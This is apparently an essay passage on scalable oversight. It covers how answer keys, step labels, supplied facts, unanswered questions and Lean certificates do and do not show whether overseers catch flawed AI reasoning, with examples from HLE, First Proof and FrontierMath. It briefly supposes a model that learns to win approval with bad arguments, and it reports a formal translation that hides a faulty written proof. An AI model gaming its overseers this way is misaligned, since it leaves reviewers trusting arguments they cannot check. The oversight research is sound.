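Wrong answer keys also misled the checkers, including strong ones. When the researchers presented a false answer as correct, checkers accepted more of the faulty solutions that agreed with it. They also reported more errors in sound solutions that disagreed with it, usually marking a correct step in the middle as wrong. Trusting an answer that the prompt called correct was reasonable, but HLE's physics answer keys aren't always reliable.

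### Most of the hidden faults were harmless

The estimate for that group is imprecise because it has only 24 hidden faults. Most of them did little damage. In eight, the model repaired the false claim or made it while exploring an approach. Seven were side remarks that the answer didn't depend on. Another seven were arithmetic or algebra slips that left the answer unchanged. In one of those, the model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a formula, and the errors cancelled when the parts were multiplied, like the two wrong rows for the cube.

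Only two solutions had a failure that mattered to the argument. One question was partly about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on its bridge. The model correctly answered "down" but gave the wrong reason, that the amplitude decreases. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a certain physical spectrum lie below 14. The model's count was right, but its argument that two of the values must be equal was wrong. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the error didn't change the count.

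Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 152 had no serious failure in the argument. For these models and questions, a right answer was good evidence of a reasonable argument, so someone who only wanted to use the answer would lose little by ignoring the steps. But none of the models was trying to get past a checker. A model that has learned to win approval might use bad arguments to reach acceptable answers much more often, and this experiment can't show how much more.

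The labels behind the scores are also uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two AI models labelled all of them after debating each other's verdicts. The lead author then combined the two sets and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the end, the lead author set the label for 42 traces, including 16 of the 24 hidden faults. The labellers also knew the reference answers, which may have made them miss faults in solutions that reached the right answer, so some of the 130 solutions labelled sound may be faulty.

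### What an answer key measures

In a sandwiching experiment, the overseer usually doesn't see the answer key. The experimenter uses the key to mark the overseer's verdicts, but it isn't suited to measuring whether the overseer followed the reasoning.

Suppose two overseers judge the 237 physics solutions, and an experimenter scores their verdicts against the answer key. The first overseer knows no physics but has the right answer to every question, and so gets all 237 verdicts right. The second reads perfectly and rejects all 107 solutions that contain a false step. Because 24 of those solutions still reach the right answer, the second overseer disagrees with the key on them and scores only 213, or 90%. The experimenter would wrongly rank the first overseer above the second.

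The second overseer is a little too strict, since most of the hidden faults were harmless. A sensible person might accept the answer about the spectrum but reject the argument for it. An experiment that allows only one verdict can't record that, so it would help to ask for separate verdicts on the answer and the reasoning. An answer key can't be used to mark the verdict on the reasoning, but several other things might work.

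### Labelling the steps

Labeling the first false step in a solution lets an experimenter test whether an overseer found the flaw or only sensed that something was wrong. In the physics experiment, checkers who could see the correct answer flagged 83.6% of the faulty solutions but named the right step in only 37.9%. They tended to point to a step after the real error, perhaps because they were working backwards from the answer, though we can't confirm this from the experiment.

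Labelling the traces requires specialists, who often disagree about where the first error is. In a pilot, six annotators labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models chose the same step in 51% of the cases where both named one.

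An overseer could therefore lose marks for choosing a step that another physicist would also have chosen. But this doesn't explain all of the checkers' failures. On the 19 solutions where both sets of labels and the final label agreed, checkers found the labelled step only 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it. Accepting a neighbouring step as correct doesn't help much, because it also makes a lucky guess more likely.

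Hidden faults are also rare, so collecting them requires labelling many solutions. The physicists found 24 in 237 solutions, about one in ten. At that rate, collecting 200 would require labelling about 2,000 solutions. Collecting 200 failures as serious as the violin one would require labelling about 24,000. Researchers could instead plant errors, as in the cube solution above, and know their location in advance. The physicists say they did not do this because planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

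An easier improvement is to choose the solutions more carefully. If every solution in the test ends in the right answer but half of them contain a fault, an overseer who only compares answers will score exactly 0.5. To score higher, the overseer must use the argument itself or some clue in how it is written.

### Giving the overseer every fact

Step labels show that an overseer missed a flaw, but not whether the overseer lacked the knowledge or the reasoning to catch it. Any careful reader can notice that the violin solution addresses amplitude when the question is about frequency. An overseer needs a calculation to see that the two values in the spectrum are different. Someone who could follow every step might still miss the wrong factor in the formula if they didn't remember the right one.

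Experimenters could separate these cases by trying the supplied-facts test on overseers, giving some the facts they need and others the same number of useless facts. If overseers find many more flaws with the useful facts, they had mainly lacked knowledge. The flaws they still miss are due to weak reasoning or inattention. Kenton and colleagues needed almost no extra work to create the condition with useful facts, because their logic puzzles were self-contained. The physics experiment didn't include this condition, so we can't tell from its results why the checkers missed flaws.

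Specialists would have to write the lists of facts, and the lists could easily give too much away. If a solution gets a formula wrong and the list contains the correct version, the overseer can find the error by comparing the two lines without understanding either. An answer key has the same problem. For the cube, the list could fairly include Burnside's lemma and a description of the 24 rotations, but not the number 66. It should also include many formulas that the solution states correctly, so that a mismatch is harder to find by scanning.

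The list controls what the overseer knows, but even a perfect one wouldn't solve the marking problem, because the experimenter would still need step labels to check whether the overseer found the flaw. The two remedies work best together, but using both means paying specialists twice.

### Questions that nobody has answered

UQ, the benchmark of unanswered Stack Exchange questions, has no answer key. Because nobody has written the answers, an overseer can't look them up and a model can't have memorised them. The overseer can judge a proposed answer only by judging the argument for it, which is close to the situation that worries oversight researchers.

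But the experimenter can't grade the overseer's judgment either until a specialist has worked through the answer. Nie and colleagues wanted automatic judges to screen answers first. In one prompt, they ask the judge whether a response is correct "in both process and conclusion" and tell it to reject answers that lack detail or contain any errors. But to test such judges, they had to use HLE's answer key.

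The same prompt tells the judge to work out its own full or partial solution first and compare the response with it. This is good advice if the judge can solve the problem. If it can't, it will compare the response with a wrong solution, and the physics experiment suggests that it might then find imaginary errors in a sound answer. Many judges will have this problem on questions that nobody has solved.

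In First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, experts set ten research problems that they had solved themselves, and AI developers submitted complete proofs. OpenAI tried all ten and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five of OpenAI's attempts were likely correct, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident about.

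Even people who know the solution to a research problem find a model's proof hard to mark. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said one lesson of the first round was how hard the proofs were to check. The team planned to hire anonymous reviewers for the second round. Research problems therefore test whether an overseer can judge an argument, but an expert may need days to mark each proof.

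### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can do some of this checking if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so it would reject a proof with a sign error. People can then know that the argument is valid without following it themselves.

Formal checking can be quick compared with expert review. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and it published both a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said it took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, so checking added about a fifth to the time. Mathematicians checking the written proof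 on their own could easily have spent months.

OpenAI followed this in October 2026 with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave a model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that two of them relied on, and revised 14 others.

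*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in the release have a complete Lean certificate, which means a machine has checked the proof. Human readers must still check the rest. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

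Finding those readers will be difficult. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He presumably had the background knowledge the paper assumed, so this looks like an overseer who has the facts but can't follow the argument, though bad writing may have been as much to blame as difficult reasoning.

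### What a Lean certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about or that the accompanying written proof is correct. When Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied whether formal and written proofs match. They start with a simple example. Let

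*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

and suppose we want to prove that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. A faulty proof factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is wrong, and *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which makes the result obvious. When the researchers' example gave this faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked for a Lean version, the model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would think that the written argument was sound.

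Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. One step of the written proof bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean results are weaker because they use five more, and they rely on a different calculation. In a second example, both the bound and its argument differ. The Lean code therefore doesn't verify the written proof, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

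Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, and people can still check a particular translation, as the team's own comparison shows.

The cube problem illustrates the limitation. Someone could prove in Lean that there are 18,192 colourings by having the computer check all 531,441 possibilities, then attach that proof to the written argument with the two wrong rows. The written argument would still be wrong even though the answer had been proved.

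People oversaw a later result in this way. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. In November they said they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

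If their check was sound, they have good reason to believe the theorem without having followed the argument, and for a theorem that may be enough. This kind of check would be much less useful for a model's argument that a drug trial is safe or that a fossil belongs to a new species, because nobody knows how to state such claims completely in Lean. The same is true of most of HLE's questions outside mathematics.

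Lean could still help with experiments on overseers. Researchers could start from a verified proof, write it out in ordinary prose, and change one step so that the formal version fails. They would then know for certain which step was false, whereas the physicists' labels could be wrong. But a person would have to check that the prose matched the code, since translation can go wrong in either direction, and the errors would again be planted.

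### FrontierMath and the hope of a pure reasoning set

Another response to HLE's faults is to leave out the trivia and build a set of hard mathematics problems. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

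Some of FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems had wrong answer keys or other defects. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

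| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, a higher share than any HLE audit found for the whole exam. Epoch may have looked harder or counted smaller faults, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a test can have many defective questions without relying on obscure facts. A problem that takes a specialist hours to solve also takes hours to check, and few people can check it. As with HLE, the corrections raised models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

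The review is an example of people working with systems that may reason better than they do. Models flagged suspicious problems, and Epoch planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a person can often confirm an error more easily than find it. But this approach would miss an error that the models had also made, because the problem wouldn't look suspicious to them.

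Like HLE, FrontierMath marks only the answer. The model submits a short program that returns a number or other mathematical object, and gets one point if that output is right. The model is instructed to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. A model that reached the right number through two mistakes that cancelled out would get full marks, so even a set made entirely of reasoning problems can't show whether a solver's reasoning was valid, or whether an overseer would have noticed if it wasn't.

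In September 2026, a few months after the correction, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, the hardest tier, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch normally leaves the tier's two public problems out of its scores, so GPT-6 Astra's score means it solved 40 of the other 41. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expanded its work on unsolved problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks.

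Saturation also makes the tier unusable for testing whether an overseer can catch wrong answers. Astra got 40 of 41 answers right, so an overseer who accepted them all without reading them would make only one mistake. Experimenters could get more wrong answers from weaker models, but then the overseer would no longer be judging the strongest reasoner. Astra's 40 solutions with correct answers would still be useful for testing whether an overseer can find flaws in an argument, provided that someone had first labelled the false steps.
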